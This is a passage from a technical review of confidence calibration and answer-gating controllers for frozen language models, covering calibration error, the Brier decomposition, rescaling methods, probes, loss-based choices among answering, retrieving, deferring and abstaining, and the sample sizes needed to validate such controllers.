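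The p > τ rule and an accuracy target can lead to different decisions even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose 60 answers score 0.99 and 20 score 0.85. Their expected accuracy together is 95.5%, so a controller with a 95% accuracy target can release all 80. The rule p > 0.95 applies to each answer separately and releases only the first 60. A threshold on a calibrated score is therefore a lower bound on the expected accuracy of the released answers, which is often higher.

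### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average score in each bin with the fraction of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 60 answers score 0.9 and 48 of them are correct, while 40 answers score 0.6 and 26 are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result can change with the number of bins.

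*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a more serious defect in ECE, using four imaginary scores for a model that is right half the time. The Brier score ranks the four more sensibly than ECE does. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

| Score given | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
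|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to correct answers, 0 to wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 to correct answers, 0.25 to wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.5 to every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A random number between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

A constant score of 0.5 has the same ECE as a score that is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. The score in the second row has the worst ECE of the four, even though thresholding it at 0.5 would separate every correct answer from every wrong one.

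A. H. Murphy published a decomposition in 1973 that explains the difference. With ȳ for the overall fraction of correct answers,

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₘ/n) × (average scoreₘ − accuracyₘ)²

resolution = Σ (nₘ/n) × (accuracyₘ − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Reliability is the calibration error computed with squared instead of absolute differences, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between bins, meaning the score separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, so no controller can change it.

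In the example with 100 answers, 74 are correct. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070, resolution is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. The Brier score is 0.0070 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194. Giving every answer a score of 0.74 would result in 0.192, so this score is slightly worse than a constant. (The decomposition is exact if all scores in a bin are equal, and approximate otherwise.)

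### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Developers correct a miscalibrated score by fitting a function from old scores to new ones on a calibration set, a collection of graded answers that they did not use for training. Two common functions work on the log-odds of the score, logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)):

temperature scaling: ĉ = σ(logit(c)/T)

Platt scaling: ĉ = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

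where σ is the sigmoid function. A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81. (This temperature is unrelated to the one that controls randomness in sampling.) Platt scaling also has an intercept b, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for image classifiers, where it divides the raw output for every class by T, and Platt scaling for language tasks, where an output is either right or wrong.

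The intercept matters for overconfident models. Temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, because it doesn't change the sign of the log-odds. If a model is right less than half the time and all its confidences are above 0.5, no temperature can calibrate it. Shen's smallest models had this problem. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets, regardless of accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of its TruthfulQA questions right, so its ECE after temperature scaling had to be at least 0.50 − 0.224 = 0.276, and Shen measured 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set reached a lower bound of this kind. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

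*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives fitted values for Laya, a small model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. On the questions with the most answer options, Laya's median confidence was 0.999. The Platt fit, with a = 0.25 and b = −0.45, lowers that to 0.78.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the original score rises, without assuming a particular curve. It takes the observed accuracies in order of score, and whenever a higher score has a lower accuracy than the one before it, it merges the two and uses their average. Suppose equally many answers score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their accuracies are 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.90. The middle two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression maps both 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.65. With few examples, the steps can follow chance fluctuations, and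 *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* warns that the method sets no minimum number of examples per step.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually reduce calibration error by similar amounts. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found ECE differences of only 0.01 to 0.03 between them, and found temperature scaling generally ineffective. Temperature scaling is Platt scaling restricted to b = 0, so there is little reason to choose it unless labelled examples are extremely scarce.

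### Why rescaling cannot improve the ranking

Rescaling scores with a strictly increasing function g preserves their order, so AUC stays the same. Releasing every answer with g(score) above τ is equivalent to releasing every answer with an original score above g⁻¹(τ), so rescaling adds no new combinations of coverage and error rate. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing when a is positive, as it was in all of Shen's fits.

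Rescaling can still make the p > τ rule worthwhile, as it did for Qwen3-14B, but any wrong answers ranked among the highest-scoring stay there.

Isotonic regression fits a step function, so it can map different confidence scores to the same value. In Shen's experiments, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept every level. Having fewer levels gives an operator fewer thresholds to choose from.

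A better ranking requires information that the original score doesn't contain. Subramani and colleagues compared rescaling with new classifiers on tool calls by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. They rescaled the probability of the whole output in several ways, and trained random forests (combinations of many decision trees) on that probability together with the model's hidden states. To measure usefulness, they gave a controller 1 − τ points for each correct output it trusted and τ points for each wrong one it rejected. They then divided its total by a perfect controller's total and averaged the result over all τ from 0 to 1. A constant score gets 0.75 on this scale if the model is right half the time.

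Platt scaling lowered the calibration error from 0.261 to 0.025 and had a usefulness of 0.788. The classifier that used the later layers had a larger calibration error, 0.063, but a usefulness of 0.872. Most of its advantage was at thresholds above two thirds, where its usefulness was 0.822 and Platt scaling's was 0.669. On summaries of scientific papers the two were nearly equal (0.784 and 0.781), so hidden states do not help on every task. Classifiers that use hidden states don't necessarily need many labels. For tool calls by the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, most of them did better with 25 training examples than two simple rescaling methods did with 1,000.

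### Eight scores for one frozen model

Alves and Vermeersch's experiment on automating a model's work shows how ECE can mislead someone choosing between scores. The frozen model, gemma-2-2b-it, answered 10,705 held-out questions and got 81% right. They compared eight scores for these answers: the linear probe, three classifiers that read only the text, the token probabilities, the confidence the model stated with its answer, and two judges. One judge was the same 2-billion-parameter model, which reread the question and answer and wrote a short reason followed by a probability. The other was Laya, without any additional training. The random forest represents the text classifiers here.

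| Score | AUC | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

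The ECE of stated confidence is a third of the probe's because stated confidence takes only a few distinct values, which lie close to the model's overall accuracy. These values therefore give almost no information about individual answers. The probe's resolution is five times as high, but before rescaling, its reliability error of 0.07 cancels this advantage, so its Brier score is no better than that of a constant prediction.

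Under Murphy's decomposition, rescaling that removed all reliability error would leave a Brier score equal to uncertainty minus resolution, which is 0.154 − 0.064 = 0.09 for the probe and 0.160 − 0.012 = 0.148 for stated confidence. (The uncertainty terms differ because asking for a confidence changed some of the answers.) Alves and Vermeersch fitted Platt scaling on nine tenths of the answers, applied it to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had rescaled the scores for all the answers. The measured Brier scores were then 0.09 and 0.15, in line with the calculated values. The probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and no score had an ECE above 0.02 after rescaling.

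The probe's original error had two identifiable causes. Its training gave correct answers reduced weight, which pushed the scores down. The grader was also stricter on the training questions, because each had only one reference answer while many held-out questions had several. When Alves and Vermeersch graded the held-out answers against a single reference too, the reliability error fell by about half. Both causes made the probe underconfident, which is safer than overconfidence because borderline answers go to a person for review.

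They then measured how many answers they could release without review at a given accuracy using each score. The columns for new datasets show results on six question-answering collections they had not used in training.

| Score | 90% accuracy | 95% | 97% | New datasets: 90% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 39.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
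| Token probability | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Laya | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same model as judge | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AUC is a poor predictor of these differences. The probe's AUC is 0.08 higher than the random forest's, but at 95% accuracy it releases almost three times as many answers. AUC averages over the whole ranking, while meeting a strict accuracy target depends on whether there are wrong answers among the highest scores. Laya has low calibration error and continuous scores, yet it can automate almost nothing at 95% accuracy.

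The probe also makes human review more productive. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sends to reviewers are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The random forest's review queue is much longer, and only 24% of the answers in it are wrong.

These percentages come from thresholds chosen on the same answers that Alves and Vermeersch used for evaluation. When they chose each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, the probe met all three accuracy targets, and its coverage at the 95% target was 61.9%. A logistic regression text classifier missed the 97% accuracy target in this test. It reached 94.2%, so its error rate was almost double what the operator would have expected.

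The six new collections contain 8,724 questions on subjects such as biomedicine, film plots and school textbooks, and the model answered 65% of them correctly. The probe ranked answers best on all six, with an average AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for token probability. But the threshold did not carry over well. At a cut-off of 0.5, the accuracy of released answers fell from 95% to 88%, and the share of correct answers released was 94% in one collection and 21% in another. The coverage figures for the new collections are a best case, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds for these figures using the new answers' grades.

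The study mostly tests how the model answers questions about a supplied passage. Almost all of the held-out answers came from SQuAD, and the six new collections also include a passage with each question. The other 164 held-out answers came from TruthfulQA, where the model had to pick an option without a passage. On these, the probe had an AUC of 0.62 and the model as its own judge had 0.66, with mostly overlapping confidence intervals. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about answers from memory. The judge and the stated confidence also came from a 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might assess answers much better.

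### Combining several signals into one score

A function of several signals can rank answers differently from any one of them. Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, describe a system called UniCR that works this way:

1. The frozen model generates one to five candidate answers, and the system computes 8 to 32 numbers from them. These include the average log-probability and entropy of the tokens, the agreement among candidates, the share of claims that retrieved documents support or contradict, and, for code, whether it passes tests.
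2. A small classifier, by default logistic regression, combines the numbers into one score. Its training minimises the usual loss for predicting correctness plus a penalty for calibration error.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that the developer has set on separate graded examples, and it either releases the answer or abstains.

The combination has the same form as a linear probe, σ(w·z + b), but each input is now a complete signal. Suppose the inputs are an average log-probability of −0.2, an agreement of 1.0 and a contradiction score of 0.6, with weights 1.5, 2.0 and −3.0 and b = 0.2. The sum is −0.3 + 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the combined score is 0.52. If the documents did not contradict the answer, the contradiction score would be 0 and the combined score would be 0.87. The controller can therefore lower the score of an answer that the model gives every time, which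 it could not do using agreement alone.

Oehri and colleagues report an ECE 18% to 35% lower than that of temperature-scaled token-level scores. They also found that removing the agreement features lowered coverage by 2 to 4 percentage points at a 5% error rate. The design is sensible, but these results are weak evidence of how well it works, because they are given only as ranges and the language models aren't named. The researchers also claim that their error control stays valid when the inputs change, although their method assumes that calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable. The formula for one of the two thresholds is wrong as printed. With a tolerance of 5%, it sets the threshold so low that about 95% of the wrong answers would pass.

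Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, give better evidence on how much a combination adds. They recorded four kinds of signal from Qwen3.5-9B while it answered: hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns, and the size and effect of each layer's contribution. Hidden states were clearly the best single signal. The combined detector raised AUC by only about 0.02 on datasets it was not trained on, even though the other signals correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong. To use those signals fully, the combined detector would have to identify the answers on which they are right and the hidden states are wrong, and it has no label for this.

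### Six signals before and after Platt scaling

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared six signals from Qwen3.5-9B as part of a study on combining human and AI judgements. Two were probes on hidden states, one linear and one a small neural network. The other four came from the model's output, and the table uses the paper's names. Frequency and entropy measure how much repeated answers agree, and direct mean is presumably an average of stated confidences.

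| Signal | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Direct mean | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |

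The large improvement for entropy is probably an artefact. High entropy means low confidence, and Platt scaling can reverse this relationship with a negative a. After rescaling, the linear probe has the highest ECE of the six signals but also the lowest Brier score, so a developer who selected by ECE would reject the signal with the best overall accuracy. However, the final Brier scores range only from 0.184 to 0.198, much less than in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, and such small differences are a weak reason to choose one signal over another.

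Shi and colleagues also found that a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration within individual datasets. They fitted rescaling functions for three commercial models on pooled questions from several datasets. ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 over all the questions, but stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel when datasets are pooled. If a model is right 90% of the time on one dataset and 50% on another of equal size, a score of 0.70 for every answer has an ECE of zero overall and 0.20 on each dataset. At τ = 0.85, the controller would withhold every answer from the first dataset, although their 90% accuracy is high enough to justify releasing them.

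The correction a model needs can vary greatly between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Developers should therefore fit the rescaling on the kind of question their controller will handle or, if it will handle several kinds, check the calibration error on each separately.

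## Choosing among several actions

To choose between answering and abstaining, a controller needs only p, the probability that the frozen model's answer is correct. If it can retrieve documents or defer to a stronger model, it also needs the probability that each of these actions will lead to a correct answer, because each can produce a different answer. It can then compare the expected losses of all the actions.

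### A table of losses

Jiang and colleagues define the loss of taking action a on input x as

ℓ(x, a) = w₁(1 − c) + w₂h + w₃k

Here c is 1 if the action leads to a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The risk h is 0 if the evidence supports the answer, 0.5 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 1 if the evidence contradicts the answer. The operating cost k is 1 for answering directly, 2 for retrieving, 2.3 for deferring and 0 for abstaining. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each part, and Jiang and colleagues mostly use 1, 1 and 0.05. They treat an abstention as incorrect but harmless, so its loss is always 1.

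If the evidence supports every correct answer and contradicts every wrong one, the losses are:

| Action | Loss if the answer is correct | Loss if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Retrieve, then answer | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| Defer | 0.115 | 2.115 |
| Abstain | 1 | 1 |

An action that ends in a correct answer with probability pₐ therefore has an expected loss of 2(1 − pₐ) + 0.05k. Suppose the frozen model would answer a question correctly with probability 0.60, or 0.70 after retrieval, and the stronger model would do so with probability 0.80. The expected losses are

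answer: 2 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.85

retrieve: 2 × 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.70

defer: 2 × 0.20 + 0.115 = 0.515

abstain: 1

so the controller should defer. For another question, the frozen model's probability might also be 0.60, but retrieval leaves it at 0.60 and the stronger model reaches only 0.61. The losses are then 0.85, 0.90, 0.895 and 1, and the controller should answer directly. The frozen model's confidence is the same in both cases, so no threshold on that confidence could make both decisions correctly.

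With these losses, deferring is better than answering directly if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than 3.25 percentage points. For retrieving, the threshold is 2.5 points. If answering and abstaining are the only options, the controller should answer when p is above 0.525. This cutoff depends heavily on the weight on risk. Without that weight, a wrong answer would be only 0.05 worse than an abstention, and abstaining would be better only when p was below 0.05.

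*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the corresponding point that the best deferral rule accounts for the expert's performance and does not simply defer where the model is most uncertain. Similarly, the most useful question to ask the user is the one whose answer most reduces the uncertainty that affects the decision, which may not be the question the model is least sure about. When a system acts in several steps, deferring early is usually more useful, because a person cannot prevent side effects that have already happened.

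### The best fixed action as a baseline

A controller is only worth building if it has a lower average loss than the best fixed action, where a developer takes the same action on every input. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) includes two fixed actions, routing every ticket automatically and deferring every ticket, as candidates alongside 99 thresholds in a test of different cost settings. A policy is chosen using the calibration set and stated costs, then evaluated once on separate test tickets.

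Fixed actions can be hard to outperform. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested a controller on questions that require combining several facts. The controller answered if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieved more passages, up to three times. After the third retrieval, it abstained if confidence was 0.3 or lower and escalated the question if confidence was between 0.3 and 0.7. Chhikara saved the model's answers and confidence values after zero to three retrievals, then replayed the controller on them, once with the raw confidence and once with confidence adjusted by isotonic regression. Both replays had the same answers available at each step, so any difference between them came from the controller's decisions.

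Rescaling raised the accuracy of released answers by 16 to 41 percentage points across all three models and both datasets, but the controller answered fewer questions. With Mistral Small 4 on MuSiQue, the harder dataset, coverage fell from 99.7% to 7.3%, and the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 15.9% to 3.3%. Retrieving three times and then always answering produced the most correct answers for every model on both datasets.

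Whether this fixed policy is better depends on the losses. On MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B answered 61.7% of questions correctly with three retrievals per question. The controller with rescaled confidence released answers to 36.0% of the questions, and 80.3% of those answers were correct. With the scoring rule from the first section (1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for none), the fixed policy scores 0.617 − τ and the controller scores 0.360 × (0.803 − τ). The controller scores higher when τ exceeds about 0.51. This comparison ignores the controller's slightly lower use of retrieval and treats escalated questions as unanswered.

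Chhikara's controller used confidence to decide whether to retrieve, but a calibrated confidence of 0.5 means only that the current answer has a 50% chance of being right, not that another passage would help. On average, an additional retrieval turned a wrong answer into a correct one 17.7% of the time and a correct answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time, but these averages don't identify which questions would benefit. Retrieval also changed what the confidence values meant. Chhikara had fitted the rescaling on answers given before any retrieval, and after three retrievals the rescaling made calibration worse for all three models.

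### How much a controller can gain

Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the improvement. Let a* be the best fixed action, and let R be the set of inputs on which some other action has a lower loss than a*. For any controller,

average gain over a* ≤ P(R) × G

where P(R) is the share of inputs in R and G is the largest possible saving on any one of them. The proof is short: outside R, no action is better than a*, so a controller cannot gain anything there. If another action is better on 3% of inputs and never saves more than 2, the average gain cannot exceed 0.06, however good the controller is.

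*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) derives the exact gain from choosing perfectly between retrieving and not retrieving on each question, when only correctness counts. The rescue rate is the share of questions on which retrieval turns a wrong answer into a correct one, and the harm rate is the share on which it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A perfect chooser beats the better fixed policy, either always or never retrieving, by exactly the smaller of the two rates. If retrieval never did harm, always retrieving would do as well as the perfect chooser.

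They tested this with frozen Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. The model first answered without documents, and the controller used the average log-probability of that answer's tokens to choose zero, one or five passages. Dong and colleagues compared it with the best policy that ignores the question, under the same limit on the average number of passages. Such a policy can use a fixed number of passages or a random mixture, such as one passage for half of the questions. If a controller and a mixture retrieve equally often,

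accuracy of controller − accuracy of mixture = Cov(S, D)

where S is 1 if the controller retrieves and 0 if not, and D is +1 for a rescue, −1 for a harm and 0 if correctness stays the same. The covariance is positive only if the questions the controller selects for retrieval benefit more than average.

The benefit of choosing when to retrieve depended on the source of the passages. When each trivia question came with its own small pool of relevant documents, adding five passages corrected 33.7% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers and turned 3.7% from right to wrong. With a general index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 14.7% and 13.2%. Compared with always using five passages, a perfect choice between zero and five could therefore gain 3.7 points with the small pools and 13.2 with the general index. With a limit of two passages per question, the actual controller gained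 1.1 and 5.1 points, respectively.

When the limit was an average of half a passage per question, the controller beat the best simple policy in all seven main settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. Some questions had to go without a passage, and low confidence helped identify the ones that needed one. The confidence score separated rescues from harms with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.74 for the first passage, but only 0.44 to 0.58 for the step from one passage to five, so it was nearly useless for deciding how much to retrieve.

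Computing the confidence score also takes time, since the model has to answer every question once without documents. This took almost as long as answering with one passage. When Dong and colleagues compared policies with equal running time, the controller kept an advantage in only three of the seven settings. In all three, the passages came from Wikipedia and the controller skipped retrieval for most questions.

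### A variational model with four actions

In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) built a small but complete multi-action system. Its language model predicts the next token of a story from a window of 24 tokens. The model's hidden units are variational, meaning they draw some of their values at random from learned distributions, so running the model repeatedly on the same text gives somewhat different predictions. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier model with such units. Ruffenach trained the new model for three passes over a small set of writing prompts and stories, then used a selection rule to pick a saved version with low prediction error and few overactive units. The controller ran on this version with its weights fixed.

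The controller combines three uncertainty signals:

1. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities after averaging them over the random passes. The controller divides it by 3.5.
2. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual passes. It is high when the passes are confident but disagree. The controller divides it by 0.50.
3. The flip rate measures how often the most probable token changes between passes. The controller divides it by 0.35.

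It replaces any result above 1 with 1. Writing e, m and f for the three scaled signals, the uncertainty score is

U = 0.40e + 0.40m + 0.20f

If the model's confidence is below 0.20, the controller adds 0.10 to U, again up to a maximum of 1. For example, an entropy of 2.8, a mutual information of 0.20 and a flip rate of 0.14 become 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, so U = 0.32 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.56. If confidence were also below 0.20, U would be 0.66.

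The default thresholds are the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of U on validation prompts. For the main experiment, Ruffenach searched over sets of three percentiles for a good combination of utility and coverage. The selected thresholds lead to these actions:

| Uncertainty score | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.607 | Answer | 1 |
| 0.607 to 0.750 | Run more random passes, then answer | 2 |
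| 0.750 to 0.892 | Add context or resample, then answer | up to 3 |
| 0.892 or higher | Abstain or escalate | 0.5 |

In the example, the controller would answer at 0.56 but run more passes at 0.66.

Ruffenach evaluated the system on 200 examples. The system answered 180 of them (a coverage of 0.90) and got 32 right, so accuracy was 0.178 on the answered examples and 0.160 overall. An example could go through more than one action, and the mean cost was 2.76. Ruffenach defines utility as overall accuracy minus 0.02 times mean cost, which gives 0.160 − 0.055 = 0.105.

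Ruffenach counts positive utility as one of six checks that the controller passed. This is a very weak check. Always abstaining has a utility of −0.01, so a positive value shows that the system is better than never answering, but not that it is better than always answering, which has a cost of 1 per example. Ruffenach does not report the accuracy of direct answers on the same 200 examples. If it matched the model's validation accuracy of 0.166, always answering would have a utility of 0.166 − 0.02 = 0.146, which is higher than the controller's.

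The stand-in could be misleading, since 200 examples is a small sample. The controller would do better than direct answering only if direct answering got at most 24 of them right. At an accuracy of 0.166, the expected number is 33, and a random sample would have 24 or fewer correct answers about one time in twenty.

Ruffenach reports a contrary result, a value of 0.0994 for errors avoided, which is the fraction of examples that direct answering got wrong and the controller got right. However, no whole number of examples out of 200 or 180 gives exactly this fraction, so the denominator is unclear. The measure also leaves out correct direct answers that the controller withheld or changed.

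The utility formula gives the controller little reason to abstain because it has no penalty for wrong answers. Answering directly is worth p − 0.02 and abstaining is worth −0.01, so abstaining is better only if p is below 1%. Running more passes is worthwhile only if it raises p by more than 2 percentage points, and a retrieval with a cost of 3 only if it raises p by more than 4. The controller doesn't estimate either increase.

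It also couldn't use U in a loss table, because neither the score nor its thresholds are probabilities. The score is calibrated only in the sense that the thresholds are set at its percentiles. The entropy signal may also be less informative than its weight suggests. The model's average loss on validation text was about 5.4 nats per token, so its entropy probably exceeds the cap of 3.5 on many inputs, and the scaled signal would be 1 for all of them.

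The experiment is also weak evidence about adding a controller to an existing language model. Ruffenach froze only the GPT-2 embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and trained the hidden layers from scratch, designing them to produce these signals. An ordinary model gives the same prediction on every pass, so its mutual information and flip rate are zero, as they were for the comparison model. The variational model predicted text slightly better than the comparison model (accuracy of 0.163 versus 0.156), but Ruffenach reports no controller for the comparison model, so the experiment cannot show whether the random hidden units improved the decisions.

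### Four classes of controller

Developers also have to decide how flexible a controller should be. Jiang and colleagues distinguish four classes, each of which contains the one before it:

1. A fixed action is the same for every input.
2. A partition router divides the inputs into a few groups and assigns one action to each group.
3. A per-input controller learns a function from the features of an individual input to an action.
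4. A prior-gated controller follows a fixed rule when a separate source of information is confident, and otherwise uses a controller from one of the simpler classes.

The best controller in a larger class is at least as good as the best in a smaller one given unlimited data, but a flexible controller can fit noise in a small sample. Dong and colleagues' retrieval experiments show this on a small scale. They tuned thresholds for trivia questions with Wikipedia passages. With 120 tuning examples, accuracy on those examples exceeded accuracy on new questions by 2.6 percentage points for one threshold and 3.4 points for two. With 960 examples, the gaps shrank to 0.5 and 0.9 points. The second threshold produced no significant improvement in any of the seven main settings.

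Jiang and colleagues derive a sample size for per-input controllers from a simplified case with two actions. A score ranks the inputs, and the controller answers directly except on the share q with the lowest scores, where it takes a fallback action such as abstaining. This pays only if the frozen model is wrong often enough on those inputs. The break-even error rate is

α₀ = (L_fallback − L_correct) / (L_wrong − L_correct)

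where each L is an average loss. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, a correct answer has a loss of 0.05, a wrong one 1.55 and an abstention 1, so α₀ = 0.95/1.50 = 0.633. Abstaining pays if more than 63.3% of the answers in the low-scoring group are wrong.

Their sample-size formula is

n = 2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / (qβ²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of labelled examples.
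- α is the AUC of the score.
- β = α − α₀ is the margin above break-even.
- q is the share of inputs that get the fallback action.
- δ is the permitted probability of mistaking a gain for a loss or the reverse, and log is the natural logarithm.

To a first approximation, the measured difference in loss has the same sign as the true difference with probability at least 1 − δ when there are at least n examples.

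The low-scoring group contains nq examples. By Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can be from the true average, the group's measured error rate differs from its true error rate by at most about √(2α(1 − α) log(2/δ)/(nq)). Setting this bound equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

With α = 0.75, q = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 0.375 × 3.69 = 1.38. A margin of 0.10 then requires 1.38/(0.3 × 0.01), or about 460 examples, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 1,840. Halving the margin quadruples the number of examples needed. Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so under their assumptions no test could avoid this growth.

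The exact figures are less certain. The formula drops a smaller term from Bernstein's inequality, and keeping it would raise the two requirements to about 610 and 2,160. However, in simulations with 4,000 repetitions per setting, 43% to 69% of the formula's sample size was enough to get the sign right 95% of the time. A more important limitation is that the proof assumes the score was already trained on other data. The formula therefore estimates how many examples it takes to check whether a controller helps, not how many it takes to train one, and it does not include the number of features.

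### Results on five benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested the first three classes on four benchmarks, fitting controllers on four fifths of the examples and measuring their loss on the rest. HallusionBench contains misleading questions about images, and A-OKVQA contains questions about photographs that require general knowledge. On these two and FOLIO, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered directly and the 7-billion-parameter version received deferred questions. SMS-Spam contains text messages to classify as spam or not. The table also includes a separate test of the prior-gated class on TextVQA, which contains questions about text in photographs. Each loss is for the best version within its class, and lower is better.

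| Benchmark | Examples | Fixed action | Partition router | Per-input controller | Examples required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 | not applicable |
| HallusionBench | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 | 23 |
| A-OKVQA | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 | 45 |
| FOLIO | 203 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 | 1,898 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 0.8463 | 0.8445 | 0.8595 | not reported |

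On SMS-Spam, a controller had little to gain by choosing among actions. Direct classification was right on 99.1% of messages, another action was better on 0.9%, and a perfect controller would have reduced the loss by only 0.003. All the actions were conventional text classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

On HallusionBench, the best fixed action was to abstain on every question, with a loss of 1.000, compared with 1.085 for always answering. The per-input controller's loss was 0.103 lower than that of always abstaining. Against always answering, which is the wrong baseline here, the reduction would have looked almost twice as large, at 0.188. "Retrieving" had a loss of 1.136, even worse than answering directly. For this action, the model described the image and then answered without consulting any documents, so the experiment does not test real retrieval.

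On FOLIO, the coarse router beat the per-input controller. The router used 12 numbers from the models' outputs to sort the problems into six groups, and gave each group one action. It reduced the loss by 0.0325, while the per-input controller was slightly worse than always answering. The estimated margin was 0.053, but with only 203 problems, the formula could only certify margins of about 0.16 or more. Two other per-input methods, adapted from earlier research on deferral, had losses of 0.748 and 0.771. The first was slightly better than the fixed action, but both did worse than the router.

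This suggests that simple routers suit small datasets, but the gain is small. Over 203 problems it adds up to 6.6 units of loss, the same as withholding twelve wrong answers. The uncertainties that Jiang and colleagues report only measure variation between random splits of the same problems, so they don't show how much the result would change with new problems. A second kind of router, a shallow decision tree, had a loss of 0.798 on FOLIO, worse than always answering, so evidently a router can be coarse and still perform poorly.

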